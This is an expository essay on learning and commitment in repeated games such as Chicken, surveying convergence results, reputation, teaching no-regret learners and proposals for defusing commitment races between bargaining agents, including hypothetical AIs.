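Recent positive results mostly concern zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) shows how to turn some guarantees about average play into guarantees about current play. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) shows that players who observe only their own payoffs can approach equilibrium at a rate of about *T*^(−1/4), where *T* is the number of rounds. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum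 Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) improves the rate to about *T*^(−1/2) for players who also see their opponent's actions. Reducing the error to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds at the slower rate and 100 times as many at the faster one.

Even in zero-sum games, researchers don't fully understand the best possible convergence rate, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026). Nobody gains by committing to an action first in these games, so the strongest convergence results don't cover the situations that produce commitment races.

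In Chicken, play can converge, but where it ends up depends on where it starts. Geelon So's talk *The Invisible Hand of Stability* (2026) explains that the conventional meanings of red and green lights are stable. The mixed equilibrium, in which drivers ignore the light and go with low probability, is unstable because small deviations from it grow.

Suppose two drivers each go straight with some probability and gradually adjust it in whichever direction earns them more. If the other driver goes straight with probability *q*, going straight earns 1 − 10*q* more than swerving. Let one driver start at 11% and the other at 10%. The driver at 10% does better by swerving more often, and her opponent then does better by going straight more often. The gap widens until the driver who started out slightly more aggressive always goes straight and gets the better outcome, while the other always swerves.

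### Learners that reason about one another

Demski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, informally claimed that agents using logical induction also more or less converge to correlated equilibria with one another. Demski added that each agent considers only the payoff from its current decision and ignores how its behaviour affects what others learn, which can make even that decision turn out worse.

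*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, a post from the same year, adapts Foster and Vohra's proof to support the claim. The adapted proof requires that, in the long run, an agent's own choice gives it no information about what the others will choose. This condition can fail if one agent is much more powerful than the others.

For example, suppose a weak agent wins Matching Pennies when the sides differ, but its opponent can almost always predict its choice and match it. If losing on heads is slightly less bad for the weak agent than losing on tails, it learns to show heads every time. This isn't a correlated equilibrium, because the weak agent would win by switching to tails if its opponent's choice stayed the same.

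The post also describes how two such agents might play Chicken. One starts out biased toward going straight on even-numbered days and the other on odd-numbered days. Each learns to swerve on the other's days, and the pattern continues after the original biases disappear, because breaking it leads to a crash. The post presents this as plausible but does not prove it.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) reaches a much broader conclusion with a formal theory. Its agents consider hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict its reward. An agent must keep testing any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects to earn, and can reject the hypothesis only if the recommended actions earn less than predicted.

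Two such agents can converge to any correlated pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee alone. In Chicken, a driver can guarantee −1 by swerving, so two drivers could learn to both swerve every time, or to take turns swerving but crash in almost 10% of encounters. Neither pattern is a correlated equilibrium. These agents judge a hypothesis by what they earned while testing it, whereas regret compares those earnings with what another action would have earned if the opponent's choice had stayed the same.

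### Threats that nobody tests

The learners so far could see or estimate what other actions would have earned. Often, though, a player sees only how others respond to what she actually does. She can then get stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium, as Ali's Planner did. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a version for several players, in which each player's beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about how others would respond to a move that nobody makes.

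Suppose one trader in the north and one in the south each earn 1 a year by charging the prices that a large company prefers. If either cut prices, the company would notice but wouldn't know which trader had done it, and it can afford a price war in only one region. A trader who cut prices would earn 3 if the company fought the price war in the other region and 0 if it fought in hers.

The northern trader is sure that the company would attack the north, and the southern trader is sure that it would attack the south. Both keep their prices high, so the company never has to act and neither trader learns otherwise.

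This outcome cannot occur in a Nash equilibrium. Let *q* be the probability that the company would attack the north. The northern trader keeps her prices high only if 3(1 − *q*) ≤ 1, so *q* must be at least 2/3. The southern trader does so only if 3*q* ≤ 1, so *q* must be at most 1/3. In a Nash equilibrium, both traders would have correct beliefs about the company and therefore the same *q*, so at least one of them would cut prices.

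The example needs a third player because, with two players who each hold a single belief, the construction in Kalai and Lehrer's proof gives a Nash equilibrium with the same observed play. The threats in that equilibrium may still be false.

Knowing the company's interests could expose the mistake. If both traders knew that a price war in the north was more profitable for the company, the southern trader would realise that she could safely cut prices. In 1999, Eddie Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine proposed a stricter equilibrium concept for players who make such inferences, as Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) explain.

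Otherwise, someone has to risk testing the threat. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique*, contrast this with a government that adopts a bad policy because of a false belief and can learn from the results that the belief was wrong. A false belief that stops someone from acting produces no such evidence, so players may never escape a bad self-confirming equilibrium unless they experiment enough.

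The table compares what learners have to do to reach each kind of equilibrium, and whether it describes their first decisions.

| Notion | What learners must do to reach it | Does it describe early play? |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | Start with beliefs that fit one another, search at random, or play a favourable kind of game, such as a zero-sum game | Only if players already have correct beliefs about one another or can rule out all other strategies |
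| **Correlated equilibrium** | Make swap regret vanish | Not as a result of learning, which brings only the average of many rounds close to it; a shared signal could provide it from the start |
| **Coarse correlated equilibrium** | Make external regret vanish | Not as a result of learning; players could start in one by binding themselves to a lottery before the draw |
| **Self-confirming equilibrium** | Best-respond to beliefs, and revise them until nothing they observe contradicts them | Not usually, because players must first see how others behave; early choices affect which threats they never test |

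## Committing against an opponent who learns

The learning rules in the previous section respond to what the other player has done and take that record as given. An opponent who knows this can choose her actions to influence what the other player learns. In Chicken, a driver facing such a learner can go straight in every round until the other driver learns to swerve, so she doesn't need to lock her steering wheel.

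### Teaching a learner

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) explained the idea in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* with a small game that two players repeat many times. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player earns 1 more from Down than from Up, whatever the column player does. But if she always plays Down, he learns to play Left and she gets 2 a round, whereas if she always plays Up, he learns to play Right and she gets 3. Playing Up earns her 1 instead of 2 a round while he is learning, and she recovers this loss after as many further rounds as he took to learn. Shoham and colleagues conclude that in such settings "one cannot separate learning from teaching".

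A player who minimises her own regret can't teach her opponent this lesson. Whenever she plays Up, she would have earned 1 more by playing Down, so she drifts back to Down and ends up with 2. The same happens in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player without regret always defects. Regret holds the other player's past moves fixed, so it leaves out how he might have responded to cooperation.

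In Chicken, suppose the learner starts to swerve only after five crashes. An opponent who always goes straight loses 50 in those crashes, then earns 1 a round and breaks even 50 rounds later. If she would otherwise have yielded and lost 1 every round, going straight puts her ahead 23 rounds after the last crash. The learner also loses 50 in the crashes, and then 1 in every later round. If both drivers always go straight to teach the other to swerve, neither learns and they crash every round.

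People seem to think like leaders when both players can do so safely. *Stackelberg Reasoning in Mixed-Motive Games* (Colman and Stirk, 2007) reports an experiment in which 100 people played all 12 basic types of game with two players and two strategies each. In nine of the types, the strategies the players would choose as Stackelberg leaders form an equilibrium, and in those games participants significantly preferred them. Chicken is one of the other three, because both drivers would lead by going straight, which is not an equilibrium.

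### What a reputation is worth

The number of crashes it takes to teach someone depends on what he believed at the start. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) studied a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents. Each opponent sees all earlier play, then plays once, at the same time as she does. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that she always plays her Stackelberg strategy, meaning the pure strategy she would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg proved that her payoff in any Nash equilibrium is above a bound that approaches the leader's payoff as she becomes more patient.

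In the lecture slides *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) proves this with the same reasoning that limits how often an opponent can surprise a player whose beliefs contain a grain of truth. In Chicken, an opponent goes straight only if he thinks there is at most a 10% chance that she will too. Each crash therefore multiplies the probability that she is the stubborn type by at least ten. If this probability starts at 1 in 100,000, she can crash at most five times, whenever the crashes occur.

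In the worst case, all five come first. If her discount factor is δ and she always goes straight, her average payoff is then

−10 × (1 − δ⁵) + 1 × δ⁵ = 11δ⁵ − 10

This is about 0.95 when δ is 0.999 and 0.46 when it is 0.99. It falls below zero when δ is less than about 0.981. At 0.9 it is −3.5, and she would do better to swerve every time.

This theorem assumes less than most equilibrium results. Wolitzky notes that it holds whenever the opponents best-respond to some belief about how an uncommitted player would act, and that player best-responds to their behaviour. Their beliefs about her can be wrong, but they have to allow for the possibility that she is the stubborn type, and she has to count on their doing so.

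A small doubt of this kind can change how a whole game is played. In Selten's chain-store paradox, a store faces a fixed number of possible competitors, one after another. Each decides whether to enter the market, and the store fights or accommodates each one that enters. Fighting the last competitor can't deter anyone, so the store accommodates it. The second-last competitor can foresee this, so it enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier competitor. Yet if the store had fought the first 100 of 1,000 competitors, the next one would have good reason to hesitate. In 1982 David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts assumed that competitors see a small chance that the store is a type that always fights. Competitors then stay out until a final stretch, whose length doesn't depend on the total number of competitors.

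The opponents in these results care only about the current round. A patient opponent might refuse to yield because he suspects that the committed player would treat him even worse afterwards. He has no such fear in Chicken, because he can get −1 by swerving when she goes straight, and she cannot force his payoff any lower. According to Wolitzky, a player who is much more patient than her opponent can still secure the leader's payoff in cases like this.

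If they are equally patient, the argument fails. The longer she is willing to crash in order to persuade him, the more persuasion he can demand before he yields. Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas showed in 1997 that reputation can fail between equally patient players even if they want the same thing. In their game, each player gets 1 if both choose a certain action and 0 otherwise. Even though each has a small chance of being committed to that action, there are equilibria in which patient players earn almost nothing.

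Teaching also takes time that a player may not have. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that when the players' actions can end a game early, play may stop before the opponents have learned. If each crash had a 30% chance of ending the series, and a driver needed five crashes to teach an opponent, the series would have only a 17% chance of lasting long enough. Teaching is therefore least useful in the conflicts Kokotajlo fears most, because nobody would survive to learn from them.

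### Leading a player who minimises regret

A player can also lead someone who has no beliefs about her. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied a game that a learner and an "optimizer" repeat for *T* rounds. The optimizer knows the game and knows that the learner's average regret will vanish. Her Stackelberg value, *V*, is the most she could earn per round by publicly committing to a mixed strategy to which the learner then best-responded. She can get an average payoff as close to *V* as she likes if *T* is large enough and the learner has no weakly dominated action. An action is weakly dominated if some mix of his other actions earns him at least as much whatever she does.

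She does this by playing the leader's strategy in every round, adjusting it slightly if the learner would otherwise be indifferent between responses. Any response except his best one then adds to his regret, so the share of rounds in which he can choose one approaches zero.

In Chicken, *V* is +1, and each crash against a driver who always goes straight adds 9 to the learner's regret. Suppose the learner's rule keeps his total regret below 9√*T*, which allows up to √*T* crashes. Over 10,000 rounds, the committed driver loses at most 1,000 in crashes and earns at least 9,900 in the other rounds, so she averages at least 0.89 a round. Over 100 rounds, however, she could lose 100 in ten crashes and earn only 90 in the other rounds.

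In some games, the optimizer can do better than *V*. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the learner has three actions. They let one payoff shrink as play gets longer, but setting it at 0.01 is simpler. The optimizer chooses the row, and her payoff comes first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Her Stackelberg value is 0. She would like to play Bottom against Right, but if she commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid.

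Now suppose the learner plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. She plays Top for 1,000 rounds, and he settles on Left. By then Left would have earned him a total of 10, Right 0 and Mid −1,000. She switches to Bottom, and Left loses its lead after ten rounds. Right then stays ahead until Mid has made up its deficit, which takes 1,000 rounds. She earns 2 in about 990 of those rounds, averaging nearly 1 over the whole game.

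The learner ends with no external regret, because he earned a total of 0 and no single action would have earned him more. But he would have gained about 990 if he had played Mid every time he actually played Right. That missed gain is swap regret, which his rule doesn't track. The same trick works against several popular learning algorithms, including multiplicative weights, because they behave similarly enough.

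Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can't average more than *V* in the long run if the learner's swap regret vanishes. In the rounds where the learner played a given action, that action must have been close to a best response to the optimizer's average play in those rounds. She could have earned about as much by committing to that average play, and no commitment earns more than *V*. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) concludes that her best reply to such a learner, in the long run, is to play the leader's strategy every round.

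Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learning rule that doesn't keep swap regret low, there is some game in which an optimizer can beat *V* by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the optimizer's advantage over a no-swap-regret learner may disappear very slowly, and that learners need stronger guarantees in games with private information or several stages.

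In Chicken, the two kinds of regret vanish together because the learner has only two actions, so nobody can average more than +1 against him. But +1 is what a leader gets, and it leaves the learner with −1. An optimizer can still lead against a learner with low swap regret; she just can't get more than a leader could.

### The slower player leads

A player can become the leader by changing her behaviour less often than her opponent. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied organisations that make predictions about people who adjust their behaviour to get a better result. One of their examples is an email provider that filters spam. If the provider keeps the same filter for months, spammers adapt to it, and the provider leads. If it retrains the filter every few hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers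 lead. A spammer then does best by writing emails that will still get through after the filter adapts.

Some ride-sharing drivers have used this against pricing algorithms. They occasionally logged off together, waited for the algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

Zrnic and colleagues proved that play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. They assume that each side always has a unique best response, that the people's average regret falls to zero, and that the faster side has time to get close to a best response between the slower side's changes. When the organisation leads, its loss must also be convex in its choice of model, so that it can find the best one by gradual improvement.

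Both sides can prefer that the same side leads. In one example, a company predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their data by up to 2 units to raise their predicted scores. With the strength of the true relationship set to 1, the shifts add 0.4 to the company's loss and raise people's scores by 0.4 if the company leads. If the people lead, they shift their data by only 1 unit, because they anticipate that the company would give less weight to data shifted further. The company's added loss falls to 0.25, and the people's gain rises to 0.5.

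In Chicken, each driver wants to be the leader, and therefore wants to be slower to adapt than the other. Suppose the first driver reconsiders her choice every 100 rounds and faces a learner who adapts after five crashes. If she goes straight for 100 rounds, she loses 50 in the crashes and gains 95 in the remaining rounds, for a total of 45. If she swerves for 100 rounds, he learns to go straight, and she loses close to 100. She can compare these totals and learn that going straight is better without knowing how he learns. But if he also reconsiders only every 100 rounds and both begin by going straight, each loses 1,000 before either can switch.

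In Zrnic and colleagues' model, only the organisation chooses its speed. If both sides could choose, each could try to lead by becoming slower than the other. Being slower gives much the same advantage as being early in logical time, since the faster player's decisions depend on the slower player's.

### When players don't know the game

Deng and colleagues' optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) examines whether players who lack such knowledge could gain it by playing. In its model, two players indefinitely repeat a game drawn at random from a list they both know. Each player gets a private signal that may reveal which game it is. Before play begins, each chooses an algorithm that will choose her actions based on her signal and everything she observes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues look for Nash equilibria in the choice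 of algorithms.

If one player knows the game, there is always an equilibrium in which she gets her Stackelberg value. In this equilibrium, she plays the leader's strategy every round, and the other player uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. He can't do better in the long run than best-respond to her, and she can't get more than her Stackelberg value from him.

The less informed player has no such guarantee. For any level of precision short of certainty, there are games in which no equilibrium gives him his own average Stackelberg value. In the example that proves this, there are two possible games, and only the other player knows which one they are playing. He would want to lead differently in each, but she prefers the way he would lead in the first, so she always acts as if they were playing that one. A driver in an ordinary car could similarly drive as if she were in a tank.

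The uninformed player may still find out which game he is playing, but he can't use the knowledge. If he did, his opponent would have switched to an algorithm that kept him from learning it. When he learns from an outside source, she can't interfere, and there is an equilibrium in which he gets his Stackelberg value.

When neither player fully knows the game, the one with the better signal can lose the advantage. In one example, the second player can learn which of two games he is in by playing a particular action once, because it always earns him between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other. The first player's payoffs are the same in both games, so she learns nothing from them. For any pair of imperfect signals, including signals that reveal nothing, and for either player, there are games in which no equilibrium gives that player their average Stackelberg value.

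Earlier studies found that an uninformed player can learn to lead. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say their result differs because those studies paired her with an opponent who responded to each move without planning ahead. Such an opponent would often do better with another algorithm.

### When both try to teach

Two patient drivers who each try to make the other yield are in something like a war of attrition. Suppose that whoever yields first swerves in every later round, that the drivers share equally from then on if they yield together, and that δ is 0.99. Winning is worth a total of 100 and losing −100. In one equilibrium, each driver who is still holding out has about a 4.4% chance of yielding each round. On average, they crash between ten and eleven times, and each driver's expected total is about −96, only slightly better than losing for certain. Even this result assumes that each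 driver correctly estimates how likely the other is to yield.

Some artificial learners are designed to teach their opponents as they learn, an approach called opponent shaping. An early example is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy in the direction that would earn it more if the other player's strategy stayed the same. A LOLA learner also estimates how its adjustment will change the other player's next adjustment, and how that will affect its own payoff. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of LOLA learners tended to reciprocate and cooperate, while pairs of ordinary learners mostly defected.

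The same rule can have the opposite effect in Chicken. Let *p* be the probability that the first driver goes straight and *q* the probability that the second does. Her expected payoff is *p* − *q* − 10*pq*. If he didn't react, she would gain from raising *p* at a rate of 1 − 10*q*, as in the previous section. But she expects him to react like an ordinary learner, who would change *q* by η × (1 − 10*p*), where η is the size of his learning step. Raising *p* therefore makes him go straight less often, which adds

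10η × (1 + 10*p*)

to the rate at which she gains. This extra term is always positive, so it always pushes her toward going straight.

Suppose two LOLA learners start by going straight 11% and 10% of the time, like the ordinary learners described earlier. If η is 0.01, they also end up with one going straight and the other swerving. But if η is 0.2, both end up going straight every time, because each learner's update assumes that the other will back off as an ordinary learner would.

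Whether mutual shaping ends in cooperation or conflict therefore depends partly on what each player is trying to teach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can successfully teach that they will return cooperation. But if two drivers each try to teach the other to swerve, at most one can succeed. They could instead teach each other to take turns swerving, but they would still need to agree on who swerves first.

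### Choosing a learning rule

A player may not want to be a learner if learning invites others to teach her. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) examines when two players would both be content to keep using no-swap-regret rules. Either could drop her rule and secure her Stackelberg value, so both will be content only if they already get close to that value. In Chicken, each driver's Stackelberg value is +1, but their payoffs never add up to more than zero. They can't both get close to +1, so at least one driver would always gain by becoming a teacher.

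Suppose the drivers will meet 1,000 times. A learner adapts to a teacher after five crashes, and two learners share equally from the start. The totals are:

| | Second driver learns | Second driver teaches |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver learns** | 0, 0 | −1,045, +945 |
| **First driver teaches** | +945, −1,045 | −10,000, −10,000 |

This game is nearly Chicken, with stakes about 1,000 times as high. It has two equilibria in which one driver teaches and the other learns, and a mixed equilibrium in which each driver teaches with a probability of about 9.5%. In the mixed equilibrium, both drivers teach in 0.9% of pairings, and they then crash 1,000 times.

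Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, proposed to judge learning rules by whether they are in equilibrium with one another. In most work on learning, players follow a given rule and the analyst asks whether play approaches equilibrium. In a learning equilibrium, no player gains by replacing her learning rule with another. Brafman and Tennenholtz also require that the rules reach a target payoff, and that any departure from them become unprofitable, within a number of rounds that grows no faster than a polynomial.

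They proved that such rules exist for repeated games in which players can observe everything relevant that the others do. The target can be each player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium or, in another version, the largest possible total payoff. If players can observe only part of what happens, such rules may not exist, although Brafman and Tennenholtz had shown in an earlier version of the work that they still do when all players have the same interests.

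A pair of rules shows how this can work in Chicken. Two drivers who don't know the payoffs first try each of the four combinations of moves once, which lowers each driver's total payoff by 10 because one combination is a crash. They then take turns going straight. If either departs from the pattern, the other goes straight in every later round. A driver who goes straight out of turn crashes, and afterwards can get no more than −1 a round. Patient drivers therefore have no reason to depart from the rules, even though they began without knowing how bad a crash would be.

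Such rules can work even when the drivers don't know the game, but each driver has to know which rule the other is using. Suppose both follow a turn-taking rule, but each rule gives its own driver the first turn. They both go straight, each treats the other's move as a departure from the pattern, and they crash in every later round. The two AIs in Kokotajlo's example go to war in much the same way.

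The players are therefore still assumed to start in equilibrium, but in their choice of rules rather than their first actions. Chicken has many learning equilibria, including some in which one driver always goes straight and the other learns to swerve, so the players again face an equilibrium selection problem. They also have far more options, because a rule must specify a move after every possible history. Just three rounds of Chicken allow about two million rules that don't randomise. Shoham and colleagues considered learning equilibrium a legitimate standard, but they doubted that equilibrium could guide players much in games with so many strategies.

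Players can race to fix and reveal their learning rules, just as updateless agents race to fix their policies. Making both drivers use no-regret rules wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues recount a 2022 study in which Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan let people choose what to tell their own learning agents about their preferences. In several types of game, there were equilibria in which people misinformed their agents. If a driver told her agent that she didn't mind crashing, it would minimise regret under those false preferences and learn to go straight whatever the other driver did.

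Players might instead learn over many encounters which learning rule to use. In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, Schipper (2022) examined uncoupled rules, which don't use the other players' payoffs. He found that players have no incentive to adopt any uncoupled rule that leads to Nash equilibrium in all finite games. Such a rule also wouldn't be evolutionarily stable, and players who used it to choose among learning rules wouldn't learn to choose it. A player would rather teach an opponent who uses the rule and get at least the leader's payoff. The result holds even if we consider only games with two players and two actions each, where simple learning usually works well.

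## Proposals for avoiding or softening the race

A driver who locks her wheel, or who keeps going straight until the other driver learns to swerve, benefits only if he gives way. He can discourage her by giving way less reliably. Other proposals let agents make their commitments conditional on each other's, delay when commitments become binding, or reduce the harm from clashes that still happen.

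### Refusing to reward the first to commit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and the risks of AI, replied to Kokotajlo that races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Suppose two players have $10 to divide and get nothing if they can't agree. He has committed to keeping $9, and she thinks $5 each is fair. If she always accepts, his commitment earns him $9. Yudkowsky would instead accept with a probability *p* just low enough that he expects less than his fair share:

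9 × *p* < 5, so *p* < 5/9 ≈ 55.6%

If she accepts 55% of the time, he expects $4.95, slightly less than the $5 he could have had by asking for $5, and she expects $0.55. Yudkowsky's example was a demand for $6, which she would accept slightly less than five times in six. Committing earlier doesn't help him, because her probability of accepting depends only on how much he demands.

The same rule works in Chicken. Suppose a driver considers the referee's coin flip fair, and the flip is worth 0 to each side on average. Against a driver who has locked his wheel, she should go straight slightly more than one time in eleven. He then expects slightly less than 0, but she expects about −1.82, compared with −1 if she always swerved.

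Kokotajlo's consequentialists would accept the $1, since it is better than nothing once the other player has made his demand. The responder's refusal isn't subgame perfect, but her rule and a fair demand form a Nash equilibrium. Two players could therefore start in equilibrium if they agreed on what was fair and the player making the demand knew the responder's rule before he committed.

If two AIs disagree about what is fair, Yudkowsky's rule only limits the damage. In Kokotajlo's example, one AI thinks it deserves 66⅔ units out of 100, while the other thinks 50 each is fair. Under the rule, the second AI would accept the demand for 66⅔ slightly less than three times in four, so they would fail to agree about a quarter of the time. That is much better than certain war but still far from safe.

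Another commenter objected that the rule deters only opponents who adapt to it. An agent that wants more than a fair share can reason the same way and commit never to compromise with people who insist on fairness. Kokotajlo agreed that such agents might exist. They couldn't exploit someone who never gave in to threats, since they would gain nothing by carrying out the threats, but they could still do a lot of harm.

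Kokotajlo thought that truly rational agents would probably handle these cases well, but wasn't confident that people would build such agents. On standard accounts of rationality, an agent should make the best response to its opponent, which works well in many settings. An AI might learn this habit early and be caught in a race before it could make itself more sophisticated.

Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the example described a property a solution should have, and that he had no way to derive the solution from first principles.

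Kokotajlo then suggested that there may be no simple algorithm, of the kind decision theorists study, that does well among many different agents who can learn about one another and modify themselves. Many humans might do better than the best such algorithm. Kokotajlo's alternatives are less tidy:

- An agent could maximise expected value but refuse any action that a built-in classifier labels as giving in to exploitation.
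- It could avoid thinking about what hostile agents might do until it had found and adopted good ways to bargain.
- It could learn from the norms of fairness that human cultures have developed, and from how well those norms worked between strangers.

If enough agents have defences like these, an aggressive commitment mostly leads to damaging fights, so agents have a reason not to make one. Kokotajlo therefore expects advanced AIs to handle races better than people do, but still treats the problem as a priority. Dai was less optimistic, because people often give in to threats, and AIs that learn from people or defer to them may do the same.

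### Moderate demands made without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post, argued that superintelligent agents would have plenty of time to choose their commitments carefully. According to the post, an agent loses the chance to commit first mainly by examining the other side's commitment, so it can think as long as it likes before looking.

The post uses the example of two agents dividing a pie, each committing to a share without looking at what the other has chosen. Unlike drivers in a game of Chicken, who can only swerve or go straight, the agents can choose from a range of demands, so a small overlap between their demands need not be disastrous.

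Suppose each demands 51% and they start with half each. Each then destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with *x*, then

*x* = 49 − ½ × (51 − *x*)

which gives *x* = 47. Together they demanded 2 points too much and lost 6. In general, if both demand *d*, each keeps 200 − 3*d*. Demands of 60% would leave each with 20%, and demands of two-thirds would leave nothing.

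The extra half-point penalty discourages agents from gambling on high demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70%, hoping the other had asked for only 30%. If the gamble failed, it would still keep 49%, as much as if it had made a moderate demand.

Within days, the post's author became less confident. Agents might predict each other by accident while deciding what to demand, so delaying a deliberate look at each other might not keep them ignorant. The author then found a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent would do better to add an exception to its commitment and give in to any opponent that had bound itself irrevocably without foreseeing the exception. This would avoid some fights without giving opponents that foresee it a reason to bind themselves. But if agents add the exception, those that bind themselves without thinking come out ahead, and the race may return.

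A reader replied that refusing to deal with an immovable opponent punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, so fewer agents will make that decision. This works only if agents can at least roughly foresee the refusal when they decide. The author still hoped that graded penalties would keep a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster. This requires the agents' ideas of fairness to be similar enough that their demands are close. The penalties make mistakes less harmful, but they don't ensure that the demands are best responses to each other.

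### Commitments that depend on each other

Agents that can read each other's commitments can also promise to cooperate only if the other does. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, neither can gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004.

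*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that these early programs were brittle because they required the opponent's code to match their own exactly. Two programs that behaved identically but used different variable names would defect against each other. FairBot avoids this problem by looking for a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

Conditional promises can also contradict each other. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) describes two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The solution is to make each commitment depend on the other commitment rather than on the resulting action. If each shop promises to undercut the other's *posted* price, both sell at $450.

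Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem for commitments of this kind in two-player games played only once. For any lottery over outcomes that gives each player at least as much as the other could hold her to, there is an equilibrium in which the players commit to that lottery. This is true even though each player is free to make no commitment and play the original game.

Each player submits a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two lotteries match, a device adds the numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome. If the lotteries differ, both players take their fallback actions.

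Suppose two drivers both submit the fair coin, with the numbers 0.7 and 0.6. The sum is 1.3, so the device uses the fractional part, 0.3, which might mean the first driver goes straight. Neither driver can bias the draw as long as the other picks her number at random, so they don't need a referee.

Conditional commitments can produce large gains. In one example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two that enter together earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Entering is always better, so even in a correlated equilibrium both enter and earn 1. With conditional commitments, they can let a coin toss decide which firm enters, and each earns 5 on average.

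But the theorem allows many other outcomes. In Chicken, the drivers could commit to the coin, to either driver always going straight, or to a lottery in which they both swerve ten times in eleven and otherwise crash. If one driver submits the coin and the other submits a lottery in which he always goes straight, the lotteries don't match, so each driver falls back on going straight to punish the other, and they crash.

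Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs "substantial coordination" to do better than mutual punishment. They suggest that players could have a default lottery, such as one that maximises their total payoff. In Chicken, maximising the total would rule out crashes but wouldn't settle who goes straight, because the total is 0 in all three outcomes without a crash.

Conditional commitments therefore make better equilibria available to players who can read each other's commitments and write them in a common format. But the players still have to start in the same equilibrium, and DiGiovanni's argument about Alice and Bob gives reasons to doubt that they would.

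### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how players bargain that never leaves any of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used, and sometimes leaves them better off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the idea in 2022. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as war would have. Neither has to lower its demands or accept the other's idea of fairness.

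Oesterheld and Conitzer considered players who send delegates to play for them and can't assign probabilities to how the delegates will play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) extends the idea to players who do assign these probabilities and maximise their expected payoffs. In its example, two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting, which happens only if the assistants choose the same time slot.

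| | Second chooses slot 1 | Second chooses slot 2 | Second chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The assistants are programs that can read each other's code. Each person can send an insistent program, which always insists on its owner's favourite slot, or a flexible one, which asks for that slot but gives in to an insistent program. Suppose the first person thinks the second will send a flexible program with probability *q* and an insistent one otherwise. Sending an insistent program earns her 3*q* on average, and sending a flexible one earns 1 − *q*, so she insists if *q* is above 25%. If he reasons the same way, both programs insist and the meeting never happens.

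A renegotiation program adds a second stage to whatever program its owner would otherwise have used, which is called its default:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it carries out its part. Otherwise, it acts as its default would have acted.

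If both assistants propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, each person gets 1 instead of 0.

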